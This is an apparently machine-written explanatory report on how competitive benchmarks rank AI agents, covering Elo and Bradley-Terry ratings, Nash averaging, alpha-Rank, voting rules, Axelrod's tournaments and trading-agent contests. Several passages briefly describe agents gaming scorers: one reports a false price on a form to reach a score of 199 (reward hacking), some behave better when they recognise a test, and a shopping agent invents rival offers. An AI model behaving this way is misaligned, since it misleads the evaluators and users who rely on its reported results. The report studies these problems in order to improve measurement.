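# Ranking Autonomous Agents That Can Adapt to the Benchmark

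## Agents, benchmarks and three kinds of adaptation

An AI agent is a program that pursues a goal by choosing a series of actions. Many current agents combine a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, with tools that let it search the web, send messages, run code or make payments. Two agents can approach the same task very differently, and the people who build or buy them want to know which does better. They usually compare agents using a benchmark, a fixed procedure that gives agents tasks or rivals and scores their behaviour. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes agent benchmarks as the standard measure of what leading AI systems can do, and says they influence investment and which models are chosen and deployed. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the January 2026 announcement of draft guidance from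 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), similarly mentions procurement among the decisions that good evaluation practice can inform.

A contest is a benchmark in which an agent's score depends on the other agents in it. The agents may trade with one another, negotiate, play poker or write programs that fight in an arena. Agents and their developers can also change in response to a benchmark. This report calls such a change adaptation. It may make an agent better at the task or only at the benchmark, and one cannot tell which from the ranking alone.

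### The parts of a contest

Suppose a researcher wants to know which of three shopping agents bargains best for a used bicycle. Real sellers would be slow to deal with, and she could not repeat the test under the same conditions, so she builds a simulation of the market in which the sellers are programs too. Three sellers offer equally good bicycles. Two will come down to €120 under pressure, and the third will not go below €180. Each agent may spend up to €200 and scores the amount it has left. The quick agent accepts the first price it receives, €150 from one of the cheaper sellers, and scores 50. The haggler buys the other cheap bicycle for €120 and scores 80. The comparer writes to all three sellers before it bids, finds both cheap bicycles gone, pays €180 and scores 20.

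The field is the set of agents in the contest and the share of each. Without the quick agent, a cheap bicycle would have been left for the comparer, and the comparer's score could have risen to 80 even though it had not changed.

Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) built a larger market of this sort, *Magentic Marketplace*, at Microsoft. Customers' agents search for a restaurant or a contractor, exchange messages with the businesses' agents, receive offers and pay. All the data are synthetic, so the researchers can repeat experiments under controlled conditions and try to manipulate the agents without harming anyone. The quick agent turns out to be realistic, because every model in their experiments showed a severe bias towards the first proposal, which made a fast response 10 to 30 times as advantageous as a good offer.

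An experimenter can also keep most of the agents unchanged. *BazaarBench* (2026) first runs a market in which 100 agents, all using the same model, buy and sell second-hand goods for 30 simulated days. It then restarts from the saved state of that market with 20 of the agents switched to the model under test. The other 80 keep the original model, so every tested model starts among the same agents. The experiment uses three such markets, each with a different original model, and counts safety failures instead of profit.

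The scorer is the code, model or person that turns what an agent did into a score. In the bicycle market, it is a single subtraction. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* calls the scorer a "grader" and distinguishes what an agent says it did from the state of the environment afterward. A travel agent may report that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database.

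The harness is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and instructions during a test. A rank depends on both the model and the harness, and small choices in the harness can affect it. *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes a platform where Google DeepMind and Kaggle, a data-science competition site, let language models play games against one another. Its chess harness sends a model the position and the moves so far, but no list of legal moves. A model that answers with an illegal move is told only that the move was invalid, and after four failed attempts it loses the game. A chess rank on this platform therefore depends on knowing the rules and notation as well as on strategy, and a harness that listed the legal moves might have produced a different ranking.

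### Why researchers use contests

Most older benchmarks are lists of questions with stored answers, and they stop distinguishing between models as scores approach the maximum. A contest has no perfect score, and Google's *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence*, the post that launched Game Arena, points out that a game gets harder as the opponent gets stronger. In *Agent Island*, Murphy (2026) likewise favors a winner-take-all game because it is always possible for a new model to beat the current leader. He adds that even this benchmark could saturate if new models stopped improving at the game.

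A contest has no ceiling, but it always produces a winner, even among weak players. Google concedes that specialised chess engines such as Stockfish would beat every frontier language model. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues therefore also match their models against Stockfish at several strengths. This ties the platform's Elo ratings (numbers fitted so that rating differences predict the chance of winning) to an outside scale, though less reliably for models whose strength falls outside the range of engine settings they used.

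A contest also needs no answer key. Checkmate, a chip count or a price settles the result, so there are no correct answers to leak into a model's training data. The main alternative is to let people or other language models vote for the answer they prefer, but Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues object that such judges apply inconsistent standards and tend to favour long or flattering answers. Not needing a key is a bigger advantage for open-ended work. In *CodeClash* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2025), language models write programs that compete for survival or resources, and it is possible to see which of two programs won without knowing what the best program would look like. Someone still has to decide what counts as winning, and that decision partly serves as an answer key.

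The remaining reason is that agents in use will meet other agents. *Evaluation of Agents under Simulated AI Marketplace Dynamics* (2026) proposes scoring agents by whether they attract users, keep them and stay viable under competition, instead of by how well each performs alone on a single request. It argues for simulation because feedback between many decision-makers quickly makes a market too complex to solve analytically. Kelly (2026), in *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena*, also sees a use in safety research, because researchers can use Werewolf, a party game in which a few players lie about their hidden role, to study how well a model deceives and detects deception with nothing real at stake.

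When agents compete against each other, a model may do better simply because many of its rivals come from the same company. In Agent Island, seven models with anonymised names confer, make speeches and vote one player out in each of five rounds, after which the eliminated players choose the winner from the remaining two. Over 999 games, Murphy found that voters were 8.3 percentage points more likely to support a finalist from their own provider, the company that offers the model. OpenAI was the only individual provider for which the effect was statistically clear, at 15.7 points. Murphy acknowledges that this voting pattern calls into question the scoring method's assumption that a model's skill does not depend on which other models are playing.

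*Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) says that a static benchmark is a fixed sample from a fixed distribution, and that a high score on it cannot show that a model will do well once conditions change. A contest against rivals has the same limit, because a particular set of opponents is also a sample.

### Who adapts, and when

**Developers can adapt an agent between submissions.** They enter the agent, study the result, revise the agent and enter it again. Sometimes the score is meant to measure the effect of these revisions. Anthropic advises teams to turn the failures that users report into test tasks and rerun them as the agent changes; a better score then means that the repair worked. But the same process makes the score misleading when outsiders treat it as evidence of how the agent performs on tasks it wasn't tuned for. *Why machines will still not rule the world* lists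 three ways scores can mislead: training on public data that contain the test items, selective reporting, and tuning towards the raters' preferences. In the bicycle market, the comparer's developer could write the names of the two cheaper sellers into its instructions, which would raise its rank without making it bargain any better.

**Agents between rounds.** In CodeClash, each model edits a set of program files, and the resulting programs play games against each other. Each model then receives the match logs and edits its files again, for 15 rounds. A model keeps no memory of earlier rounds except what it has written into its own files, and in the standard version it cannot see its opponent's code. The benchmark tests whether models can learn from the last round, since a model can lose an early lead once its opponent works out how to counter its program.

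The same ability would distort the results of Game Arena's poker contest. To reduce the role of luck, the organisers deal each shuffled sequence of 100 hands twice, and the players swap seats and cards for the replay. An agent that carried notes from the original deal into the replay would know every card in advance, so its winnings would reflect its memory of the cards. The organisers avoid this by making each run of 100 hands independent of the others.

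**Agents during a test.** By contrast, the organisers want the models to adapt within a run of 100 hands. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues give each model the full text of the earlier hands and show it both players' private cards after every hand, to measure how well it reads and exploits an opponent's habits. Earlier computer poker competitions mostly treated each hand separately, so they did not measure this skill.

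An agent can also adapt to the scorer during a test. Suppose the scorer in the bicycle market reads the price from a form the buyer fills in. An agent that pays €180 and enters €1 gets a score of 199. This is reward hacking, which means raising the score without doing the task the score is meant to measure. An agent may also judge that it is being tested, which is known as test recognition, and behave better than it would in use.

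It is not always easy to tell whether an agent has shown skill or spoiled the measurement. Anthropic reports that its model Claude Opus 4.5, in a simulated customer-service task about booking a flight, found a loophole in the airline's policy that gave the customer a better result than the expected solution. The scorer marked the attempt as a failure. NIST, in a late-2025 discussion of cheating on evaluations, judges such cases by the evaluator's intent, so an unintended solution is a problem for the measurement whether or not the model broke an explicit rule or could have known better. This criterion is sound for its purpose, but it makes the meaning of a score depend on what the evaluator wanted to measure. An evaluator interested in obedience to airline policy and one interested in help for the customer could judge the same booking in opposite ways. NIST also notes that loopholes harm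 the ranking, because they in effect penalise models that keep more closely to the intended task.

The harmful cases follow Goodhart's law, in which a measure stops being a reliable sign of what it was chosen to measure once people start to chase it. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) traces the idea to the economist Charles Goodhart, who proposed it in 1975 after monetary indicators broke down when central banks adopted them as targets. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak form, in which pushing the measure further doesn't help the real goal, from a strong form, in which it does harm. They prove that the outcome depends on the tail of the distribution of gaps between measure and goal, meaning how often very large gaps occur.

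This matters for rankings because first place goes to the agent with the highest score. If fifty agents have roughly equal ability, and most scores overstate it a little but two overstate it enormously, one of those two agents will very probably rank first.

### The argument from first place

People often conclude directly from a ranking that the top agent is the one to use. That conclusion is reasonable only if six premises are true. If one of them is false, the top-ranked agent may still be the best choice, but the ranking is much weaker evidence for that.

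1. The results fit one order. If the haggler usually beats the comparer, the comparer usually beats the quick agent and the quick agent usually beats the haggler, no agent is simply the best of the three.
2. The order holds against other rivals and in other scenarios, including those that the agent will meet in use.
3. The order did not come from repeated tries or from training on the test.
4. The agent earned its score by doing the task.
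5. The score omits nothing that matters, such as conduct, which is how an agent treats others and keeps to rules while it pursues its goal. A shopping agent that invents rival offers may well save the most money.
6. The behaviour repeats, both from one run to the next and outside the test.

The following sections test these premises in turn.

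## Turning match results into a ranking

A contest produces a table of how often each agent beat each of the others. To publish a ranking, the organisers have to reduce this table to one number per agent. The usual method assumes that the results fit one order, which is premise 1 of the argument from first place.

### Elo ratings and the Bradley-Terry model

The statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published the standard model in 1952. It gives each agent a strength, and the difference between two strengths determines how likely one agent is to beat the other. Elo ratings, which Arpad Elo introduced for chess, express the same idea on a different scale. If R(A) and R(B) are the ratings of agents A and B, then

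P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R(B) − R(A)) / 400))

Suppose A is 100 points ahead. The exponent is −0.25, and 10^−0.25 is about 0.56, so A's chance of winning is 1/1.56, or 64%. A lead of 200 points gives 76%, and a lead of 400 gives 91%.

The model makes the strong assumption that odds multiply. A 64% chance of winning means odds of about 1.78 to 1. If A has these odds against B, and B has them against C, then the model predicts that A's odds against C are 1.78 × 1.78, or about 3.16 to 1, which is a 76% chance. It predicts this even if A and C have never met. This lets organisers rank agents that have not all played one another, but the prediction can be wrong.

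Maximum likelihood, one of two common ways to find the ratings, uses all the results at once. For any trial set of ratings, the formula gives a probability for every recorded result, and multiplying these gives the probability of the whole record. A computer adjusts the ratings until that probability is as high as possible. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) proves that, when all pairs count equally, the best fit makes each agent's predicted win rates add up to the same total as its actual ones. The ratings therefore preserve how much an agent won but not which opponents it beat, so many different tables of results lead to identical ratings.

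Elo's own procedure updates the ratings after each match:

new rating = old rating + K × (result − predicted chance of winning)

The result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and K is usually 16 or 32. With K at 32, a favourite with a 64% chance of winning gains 11.5 points for a win and loses 20.5 for a defeat. Updating ratings after each match suits human players, who improve and decline, but it makes the final ratings depend on the order of the matches, which only adds noise when agents stay the same. Chatbot Arena (now called Arena), a site where people vote for the better of two anonymous language models' answers, began with Elo and later moved to a Bradley-Terry fit. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) describes the Bradley-Terry fit as more robust and better grounded in statistics.

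Both methods need results from pairs of players. For matches with three or more participants, organisers can use TrueSkill, a system from Microsoft researchers that stores an estimated skill and an uncertainty for each player and updates both from the finishing order. Lanctot, Larson and colleagues (2023) note in *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* that TrueSkill rests on foundations similar to Bradley-Terry. Organisers can instead split a large match into pairs, so that a seven-player game counts as 21 results.

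The organisers also have to decide what counts as a result. In *GENSTRAT*, Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues (2026) had twelve language models play 50 computer-generated card betting games in more than 40,000 matches. They had told the models to win as many chips as possible, so they fitted the ratings to chip margins instead of wins. GPT-6 Astra came first, at 0.72 chips per game above the average, though its lead over the next three models was within the margin of error. When they refitted the ratings to the same matches using only wins and losses, the order changed somewhat, and the two rankings had a correlation of 0.77. Both rankings are legitimate, but a user who cares about the size of a loss needs the one based on chips.

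### What a copy does to a cycle

Suppose agent A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 70% of the time, in a cycle like rock-paper-scissors. Each agent wins 70% of its matches against one rival and 30% against the other, so all three average 50% and receive the same Elo rating. The tie is reasonable, since no agent is better than both of the others. But equal ratings wrongly predict an even match for every pair.

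Now someone enters an exact copy of B. The copy has the same results as B against A and C, and it splits its matches with B evenly.

| Agent | Against A | Against B | Against B's copy | Against C | Average before | Average after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 70% | 70% | 30% | 50% | 56.7% |
| B | 30% | – | 50% | 70% | 50% | 50% |
| B's copy | 30% | 50% | – | 70% | – | 50% |
| C | 70% | 30% | 30% | – | 50% | 43.3% |

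A now leads and C is last, though no agent has changed. A new Bradley-Terry fit puts A about 70 Elo points above C, which predicts that A will beat C 60% of the time, when the true figure is 30%. A's developer could have caused this deliberately, or an organiser could have caused it by accident by entering two versions of one popular model.

Copies can also distort ratings when the results contain no cycle. In an example from Lanctot and colleagues, A beats B 55% of the time, B beats C 52% of the time and A beats C 90% of the time. With ten copies of B in the field, the many close matches against B outweigh A's lopsided results against C, and Elo predicts that A will beat C only 63% of the time.

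A developer can also gain by luck from entering copies of its own agent. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (Hays, Li and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the Bradley-Terry model is exactly right. Even then, each copy collects its own votes, so its score has its own random error, and the developer needs only one copy to score high. This advantage would disappear with unlimited votes, but scores on Arena are close together. When the paper was written, the first-place model won 58% of its matches against the twentieth-place model, a gap of only 56 Elo points. The paper's simulations, calibrated to Arena data, show that some models could improve their rank substantially with one or a few copies.

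They propose that each developer rank its own models in advance. If the fitted scores contradict the developer's order, all the models involved receive the lowest of their scores. A developer that ranks a copy below the original then gains nothing when the copy is lucky, because the copy's score drops to that of the original. Copying may still give some advantage, but they prove that its upper limit shrinks with the square root of the number of votes per pair. This method corrects for luck but not for the distortion in the cycle above, which would persist even with unlimited matches.

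### Nash averaging

Balduzzi and colleagues wanted ratings that stay the same when copies are added. Their method, Nash averaging, first converts each win rate p into log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). A win rate of 70% becomes ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85, and 30% becomes about −0.85.

The next step is an imaginary game in which two players each pick an agent from the table and receive the log-odds of their agent beating the other's. Always picking A would be a mistake, because the opponent could respond with C. A player does better by choosing at random from a mix of agents. An equilibrium is a pair of mixes from which neither player can gain by switching alone. If there are several, Nash averaging uses the one that spreads its weight most evenly. An agent's rating is its average log-odds against that mix.

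In the original cycle, the equilibrium gives each agent a weight of 1/3. A gains 0.85/3 from its matches against B and loses the same amount against C, so its rating is 0, as are the ratings of B and C. When the copy of B enters, the two split B's original weight, because they are the same choice to someone playing the imaginary game. The weights become 1/3 for A, 1/6 for B, 1/6 for the copy and 1/3 for C. A's rating is now 0.85/6 + 0.85/6 − 0.85/3, which is still 0, and all four agents tie.

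If one agent has better than even odds against every other, the equilibrium consists of that agent alone. Nash averaging then ranks the rest by how well they do against that agent, which can make the rankings jump suddenly. In an example from Balduzzi and colleagues, converted here into win rates, A beats B 82% of the time, B beats C 82% of the time, and A and C are almost level. If C wins 51% of its matches against A, the three form a cycle and all have a rating of 0. If A wins 51% instead, A becomes the sole agent in the equilibrium, and B falls from a tie for first place to last, with a rating of about −1.5, even though none of B's own results has changed. B's average win rate would have stayed at 50%, and A's would have risen only from 65.5% to 66.5%.

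Another objection is that the equilibrium weights rivals as an adversary would, to make the best agents look as weak as possible. The effect is clearest when researchers apply the method to agents and tasks, with one imaginary player choosing an agent and the other choosing a task. Lanctot and colleagues tried this on AgentBench, a set of eight tasks for language-model agents. The equilibrium put all the weight on two tasks, with 86.5% on web shopping, the only task on which GPT-4 did not come first. Under these weights, GPT-4 tied with the older GPT-3.5 Turbo. On results from 54 Atari games, only four games received any weight, and three of those lost all their weight after the researchers added a human and a random player.

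Balduzzi and colleagues acknowledge that their method is adversarial and takes control away from the user. An adversarial view makes sense for poker and for the trading contests in the next section, where opponents look for weaknesses. Someone who wants a shopping agent to deal with ordinary sellers has less reason to adopt it.

Nash averaging also applies only to contests between two sides in which one side's gain is the other's loss. *Deviation Ratings* (Marris, Liu and colleagues, 2025) extends resistance to copies beyond this case. In its method, a coordinator draws a combination of choices, one for each participant, from a known distribution. The distribution is an equilibrium if no participant would gain by ignoring the coordinator and always choosing the same agent. An agent's rating is the change in a participant's payoff from always choosing that agent, which is zero or negative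 at equilibrium. The method finds the equilibrium that makes the highest rating as low as possible, fixes the ratings this determines, and repeats the step for the remaining agents. Marris and colleagues suggest that Chatbot Arena is naturally a contest with three participants, two who choose models and one who chooses the prompt.

### Alpha-Rank and voting

Omidshafiei, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2019), in *α-Rank*, raise other objections to Nash equilibria. Outside two-player contests with opposed interests, equilibria are hard to compute, there may be several, and agents that learn from one another often cycle instead of settling into one. Their method, alpha-Rank, orders agents by how common they would be in the long run if people kept switching to agents that did better.

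Suppose 50 players all use the same agent, and one of them switches at random to another agent. The players then repeatedly compare their results in pairs, and one may copy the other's agent. A player is more likely to copy a better agent than a worse one, and a setting called α controls how much more likely. Random switches are so rare that the new agent either takes over the population or vanishes before the next switch. If both agents are equally good, the new one takes over with probability 1/50, or 2%. If the new agent scores 1 and the old one scores −1, and α is 0.1, the formula in the paper gives it about an 18% chance of taking over.

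These probabilities show how often the population moves from each agent to every other. An agent's score is the share of time the whole population uses it. In rock-paper-scissors, each option gets one third.

Alpha-Rank can handle contests with more than two players and contests in which the players have different roles, but copies can still affect its ranking. When α is very high, a better newcomer almost always takes over and a worse one almost never does. In the earlier cycle of A, B and C, with the copy of B included, two agents can then displace C, so the population leaves C twice as fast as it would without the copy. Either of them then gives way to A, which only C can displace. The population ends up spending 40% of its time on A and 20% on each of the other three agents, so A is first again. The ranking also depends on α. *OpenSpiel* (2019), which describes a software library that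 includes alpha-Rank, says that α must be high enough for the ranking to match the theory behind it, and suggests trying a range of values.

Lanctot and colleagues treat each task or match as a voter that ranks the agents, then combine the rankings with a voting rule. Since each voter supplies only an order, nobody has to decide how many points in one game equal a point in another. Unlike Elo, many voting rules also guarantee first place to an agent that a majority of voters prefer to each of its rivals. In their example of a five-event contest, one agent beats both of its rivals in most events, yet Elo gives it the same rating as one of them.

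The rules differ in how they treat copies. Copeland's rule, which ranks agents by the number of rivals they beat, would put A first in the cycle with the copy, because A beats both B and the copy. Lanctot and colleagues prefer maximal lotteries, which resist copies. This rule uses an imaginary game like the one in Nash averaging, but each task is a voter, and the payoff is the number of tasks that favor one agent minus the number that favor the other. Every task keeps its vote, so the game cannot discard most of the tasks the way Nash averaging did on AgentBench.

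They also tested whether voting predicts results better than Elo, using 31,049 human games of Diplomacy, a seven-player board game of negotiation and betrayal. They ranked the players using most of the games and predicted the finishing order in 3,000 others, repeating this for 50 random splits. Copeland's rule had the lowest error and was clearly more accurate than Elo. The Borda count, which awards points for each finishing place, was clearly less accurate than Elo. Copies can distort Copeland's rule, however, so an organiser may have to choose between accuracy on past games and protection against manipulation. Voting also discards the size of each win, as Marris and colleagues point out, so it would be a poor fit for a contest in which the size of a loss matters.

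### How common cycles are

Cycles occur between strong programs. Balduzzi and colleagues give an example from Go with two versions of DeepMind's AlphaGo and an older program, Zen. The first version of AlphaGo beat the second 70% of the time, the second beat Zen every time, and Zen beat the first 60% of the time. Elo predicted the wrong favourite in two of the three pairings. An extended rating that gives each agent two extra numbers to describe its style predicted all three correctly.

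Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020), in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, studied nine games, including tic-tac-toe, Connect Four and StarCraft II. For most of them, they generated about 1,000 agents by varying how far ahead a search program looked and how it made random choices. Some agents were trying to lose. The researchers then computed the equilibrium of the results table, set aside the agents in it as the top group, and repeated this with the rest. A large group means many agents that beat one another in cycles. The groups were small among the best and worst agents and largest in the middle, like a spinning top. *JiangJun* (2023) found the same pattern in more than 10,000 online games of xiangqi, or Chinese chess, so it is not limited to artificial agents.

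Czarnecki and colleagues also prove that Go contains a cycle of at least 2^1000 strategies. The proof uses players who identify themselves through their opening moves and then win or lose according to a prearranged table. It shows that very long cycles are possible, but not that they occur among players anyone would enter in a contest.

The spinning-top shape supports premise 1 when the leading agents are close to the best possible play. Language models may not be, at least in chess, where they are weaker than specialised engines, so they could be in the wide middle of the top, where cycles are most common. Some games also lack the narrow tip. In Blotto, where each player divides a fixed force among several battlefields, Czarnecki and colleagues found that the groups kept growing as play improved. Contests over how to divide a budget may resemble Blotto more than chess.

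Direct evidence on language models is more reassuring. In Shadarevian and colleagues' card games, the higher-ranked model came out ahead in 41 of 47 pairings. A cycle requires at least one result against the ranking, and none of the six exceptions was statistically significant. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, examined 1.8 million votes from Chatbot Arena and found that statistical models that allow for cycles predicted unseen votes almost no better than ordinary Bradley-Terry scores.

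Bakshi and colleagues found that one score per model gives the wrong odds between closely related models. Llama 3 70B beat Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of their decisive votes, while their results against other models implied 60.3%. This is probably because similar models share most of their strengths and weaknesses, so the few differences decide the vote more consistently. Between versions of the same model, votes were 1.37 times as decisive as the scores implied, which would turn a predicted 70% into 76%. Correcting for this hardly changed the order of the leaderboard, but a company that wants to know how often its new version beats the old one should compare them directly.

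Cycles seem to be more common when the scorer is less consistent or when a ranking combines different goals. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reports cycles among sets of three models when another language model judges their answers. These cycles may come from the judge rather than the models. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) treats measures such as accuracy, running time and length of output as voters, and finds at least one cycle in 51 of the 57 subjects of MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test. The search covered every set of three measures and every set of three models, so it had many chances to find one. Still, a buyer who wants an accurate, fast and brief agent may find that no model is best overall, even if each measure gives a clear order.

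Near-ties are a more common problem than cycles on a leaderboard with a single measure. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025) shows that removing two of 57,477 votes changed the top model on Chatbot Arena from one preview version of GPT-4 to another. The researchers searched for the most influential votes, so removing two at random would rarely have that effect. On Webdev Arena, removing 18 of 10,501 votes was enough to change the leader. A reader could treat such models as tied, but when Hays and colleagues wrote, Arena gave every model a separate rank.

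## How the field of rivals decides the winner in trading contests

A ranking can fit every result in a contest and still change when different agents enter. Premise 2 of the argument from first place is that the order holds against other rivals and in other scenarios. Trading contests are a good test of the claim about rivals because researchers have run them since 1990 and kept many of the programs, so they can replay an old contest with different rivals.

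### Axelrod's tournaments

In 1980, the political scientist Robert Axelrod reported two tournaments that were an early model for these contests. The programs played the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. They get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. Defecting scores more points in any single round, but when the same two players meet repeatedly, each can punish the other's defections.

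In Axelrod's first tournament, each of 14 programs played the others, a copy of itself and a program that moved at random. *Evolutionary games on graphs* gives the length of each game as 200 rounds. The winner was Tit for Tat, which cooperates in the first round and then repeats its opponent's last move. Axelrod published the results and invited new entries, and Tit for Tat won again in a second tournament of 63 programs.

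Tit for Tat won both of Axelrod's tournaments, but its first win helped to create a field that suited it in the second, so the two wins are weaker evidence that it does well against anyone. Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025) point out in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament* that the second group of entrants knew how the first tournament had ended, and that many of them wrote programs that resembled Tit for Tat or cooperated well with it. Axelrod had worked out that Tit for Two Tats, which retaliates only after two defections in a row, would have won the first tournament. It came only 24th in the second, where some of the new programs exploited opponents that were slow to retaliate.

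Knight and colleagues got the surviving code from the second tournament running again and repeated the contest 25,000 times. Some programs make random choices, so the results vary. Tit for Tat won about 63% of the repeats, and a program by Otto Borufsen, which had originally come third, won 31%. Borufsen's program mostly plays like Tit for Tat, but can break out of a run of mutual retaliation, and every 25 moves it checks whether its opponent seems random or hostile.

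The researchers then added programs from a later tournament by Stewart and Plotkin, and combined the original entries with 209 newer programs. Separately, they gave every move in the original contest a 1% chance of being reversed.

| Contest | Tit for Tat | Borufsen's program |
|---|---|---|
| Original 63 programs | 1st | 2nd |
| With Stewart and Plotkin's programs added | 4th | 2nd |
| Original 63, with 1% of moves reversed | below 10th | 10th |
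| All 272 programs | below 16th | 16th |

Small changes to the field mattered less, and Tit for Tat was hard to beat as long as most of its rivals came from the original field. When Knight and colleagues added one to four of the newer programs, in every possible combination, it still won between 61% and 85% of the contests. In the largest contest, the top places mostly went to programs that researchers had trained by automated search. These programs cooperated with one another but exploited weaker opponents.

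In a 2004 rerun of the tournament, a team from the University of Southampton entered 60 programs that recognised one another by a prearranged series of opening moves. When two of them met, one then kept cooperating while the other kept defecting and collected 5 points a round. Against outsiders, the helpers defected to keep their opponents' scores down. The team took the top three places, while many of its helpers finished near the bottom. Ordinary copies can distort a rating, as in the previous section, but these helpers also gave the winners points that a program entered alone would not have received.

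### Auctions and the trader that waits

Most research on trading programs uses the continuous double auction, the mechanism behind most large financial markets. Any buyer can announce a bid at any time, any seller can announce an asking price, and anyone can accept the best price on the other side. In experiments, each trader has a private limit. If a buyer with a limit of €100 and a seller with a limit of €60 trade at €75, the buyer gains €25 and the seller €15. Neither knows the other's limit, so a trader that moves too soon may get a poor price, and one that holds out may miss the trade.

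In 1990 and 1991, the Santa Fe Institute held a tournament for programs in a simplified version of this market. Traders first posted their prices simultaneously, and the holders of the best bid and the best asking price could then accept each other's offer. Entrants could play practice games over the internet beforehand and adjust their programs to likely rivals. *Characterizing effective trading strategies* (Rust, Miller and Palmer, 1994) compared 30 of the programs. A simple rule of thumb clearly beat more complex programs that predicted future prices statistically.

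The winning program, by the economist Todd Kaplan, mostly waited for other traders to bring the best bid and asking price close together, then took the deal. It therefore depended on others to find a good price. As the strategy spreads, fewer traders reveal what they are willing to pay, and if everyone waits, nobody makes the first offer. Miller, Palmer and Rust (1992) found that the tournament's markets usually captured almost 100% of the possible gains from trade, but those markets contained a variety of programs. The tournament result therefore supports entering one such trader in a mixed market, but is much weaker evidence about a market in which everyone has copied the winner.

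### How the Adaptive-Aggressive trader lost its standing

For more than a decade, many researchers considered Adaptive-Aggressive (AA) the best published program for continuous double auctions. Krishnen Vytelingum introduced it in 2006. AA uses a moving average of recent trades to estimate the price at which supply meets demand, then decides how hard to push for a deal. In about 25,000 simulated market sessions, it narrowly outperformed two older programs, ZIP and IBM's GDX. ZIP gradually adjusts its profit margin in response to the market, while GDX estimates how likely each price is to be accepted. In later experiments, AA also beat human traders.

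Snashall and Cliff (2019), in *Adaptive-Aggressive Traders Don't Dominate*, describe how AA lost this reputation. In a 2015 master's thesis, Vach varied the proportions of AA, GDX and ZIP traders in the market. Of the 25 mixes in which at least two of these strategies competed, GDX came first in 14, AA in 10 and ZIP in one. A single ZIP trader among five AA traders earned 99.5% of the profit that theory predicted for it, while the AA traders earned 88.5% of theirs.

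Cliff then ran more than 3.4 million market sessions, varying the mix of four programs. In traditional markets, where all traders receive their orders together and prices stay steady for long periods, AA did about as well as the others. When he let orders arrive continuously and made the underlying price follow movements from real markets, AA did very badly. Overall, it lost to both ZIP and Shaver, a program that improves on the best current price by a penny whenever it can do so without a loss.

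Cliff attributed the result to his more realistic market. Snashall and Cliff tested this explanation in the markets Vytelingum had used to test AA, and added harder ones with several price shocks or continuously moving prices. Each session had 16 buyers and 16 sellers. The researchers ran every possible mix of four programs 100 times, for more than a million sessions. Three of the programs were always AA, GDX and ASAD, a variant of ZIP. The fourth was either ZIP or ZIC, which picks random prices but never trades at a loss. The scores below are average profits as a percentage of the profit that theory predicts. A program can score above 100% by taking some of its rivals' share.

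| Market | Fourth program | AA | GDX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady prices, orders arrive together | ZIP | 99.7 | 98.9 |
| Steady prices, orders arrive together | ZIC | 95.1 | 95.8 |
| Steady prices, orders arrive continuously | ZIP | 99.0 | 99.9 |
| Steady prices, orders arrive continuously | ZIC | 95.3 | 98.2 |
| Shocks or moving prices | ZIP | 90.0 | 93.8 |
| Shocks or moving prices | ZIC | 85.1 | 89.8 |

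In the first two rows, replacing one rival changed the leader, although the gaps are under one point. GDX had a clearer lead when prices moved. Snashall and Cliff conclude that AA had kept its reputation as the best because nobody had tested it against enough combinations of rivals. They attribute this to researchers repeatedly using the economist Vernon Smith's 1962 experiment design, which suited AA.

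GDX's lead also depends on choices the experimenters made. The averages give every mix equal weight, but a real market could stay close to one mix. The simulation gave each program as much time as it needed to choose a price. In a separate timing test, GDX took about 78 microseconds and AA about 6, so in a fast market AA could act several times before GDX acted once. *Which Trading Agent is Best?* (2020) reports that the agents' ranking changes when the simulation runs them in parallel. *Methods Matter* (2020) reports that a trader with no intelligence routinely outperforms AI-based ones.

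### The supply-chain game

In the Santa Fe and AA research, the experimenters chose the field of rivals. The Trading Agent Competition, an annual research tournament that began in 2000, shows what happens when developers watch one another and respond. In its supply-chain game, introduced in 2003, six programs run rival computer manufacturers for 220 simulated days, and the one with the most profit wins. Each program buys components, schedules its factory and bids for customers' orders, with about 15 seconds for each day's decisions.

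The trouble began with the rule for component prices:

price = base price × (1 − ½ × free capacity / total capacity)

Here, capacity means the number of components a supplier can make by the delivery date. On the first day nobody has ordered anything, so all of the capacity is available and the price is half the base price, the lowest possible. An agent could save money by ordering most of a year's components immediately. If all six agents did so, they would commit to huge stocks before they knew how many computers customers wanted. If demand turned out to be low, they would have to sell at a loss.

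In *Strategic Interactions in the TAC 2003 Supply Chain Tournament*, Estelle, Vorobeychik and colleagues traced how the strategy of placing large early orders spread. The University of Texas agent, TacTex, was the first to use it aggressively, asking every supplier for 8,000 of each component in its first qualifying game. Other successful agents soon adopted it, and by the second seeding round, so had every agent ranked above the researchers' own entry, Deep Maize.

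The Deep Maize team had designed its agent to respond to demand over the course of the game. Large early orders left little room for that, so the team decided to block them. On the first day, Deep Maize asked each supplier for 85,000 units of each component, or 170 days of the supplier's production, for delivery by day 30. No supplier could deliver that many in time, so each offered either a partial delivery by day 30 or the full order much later, and reserved its capacity while it waited for an answer. Suppliers then had almost nothing left to offer other agents that sent requests on the first day. Deep Maize accepted the partial deliveries and rejected the full orders, which freed the capacity.

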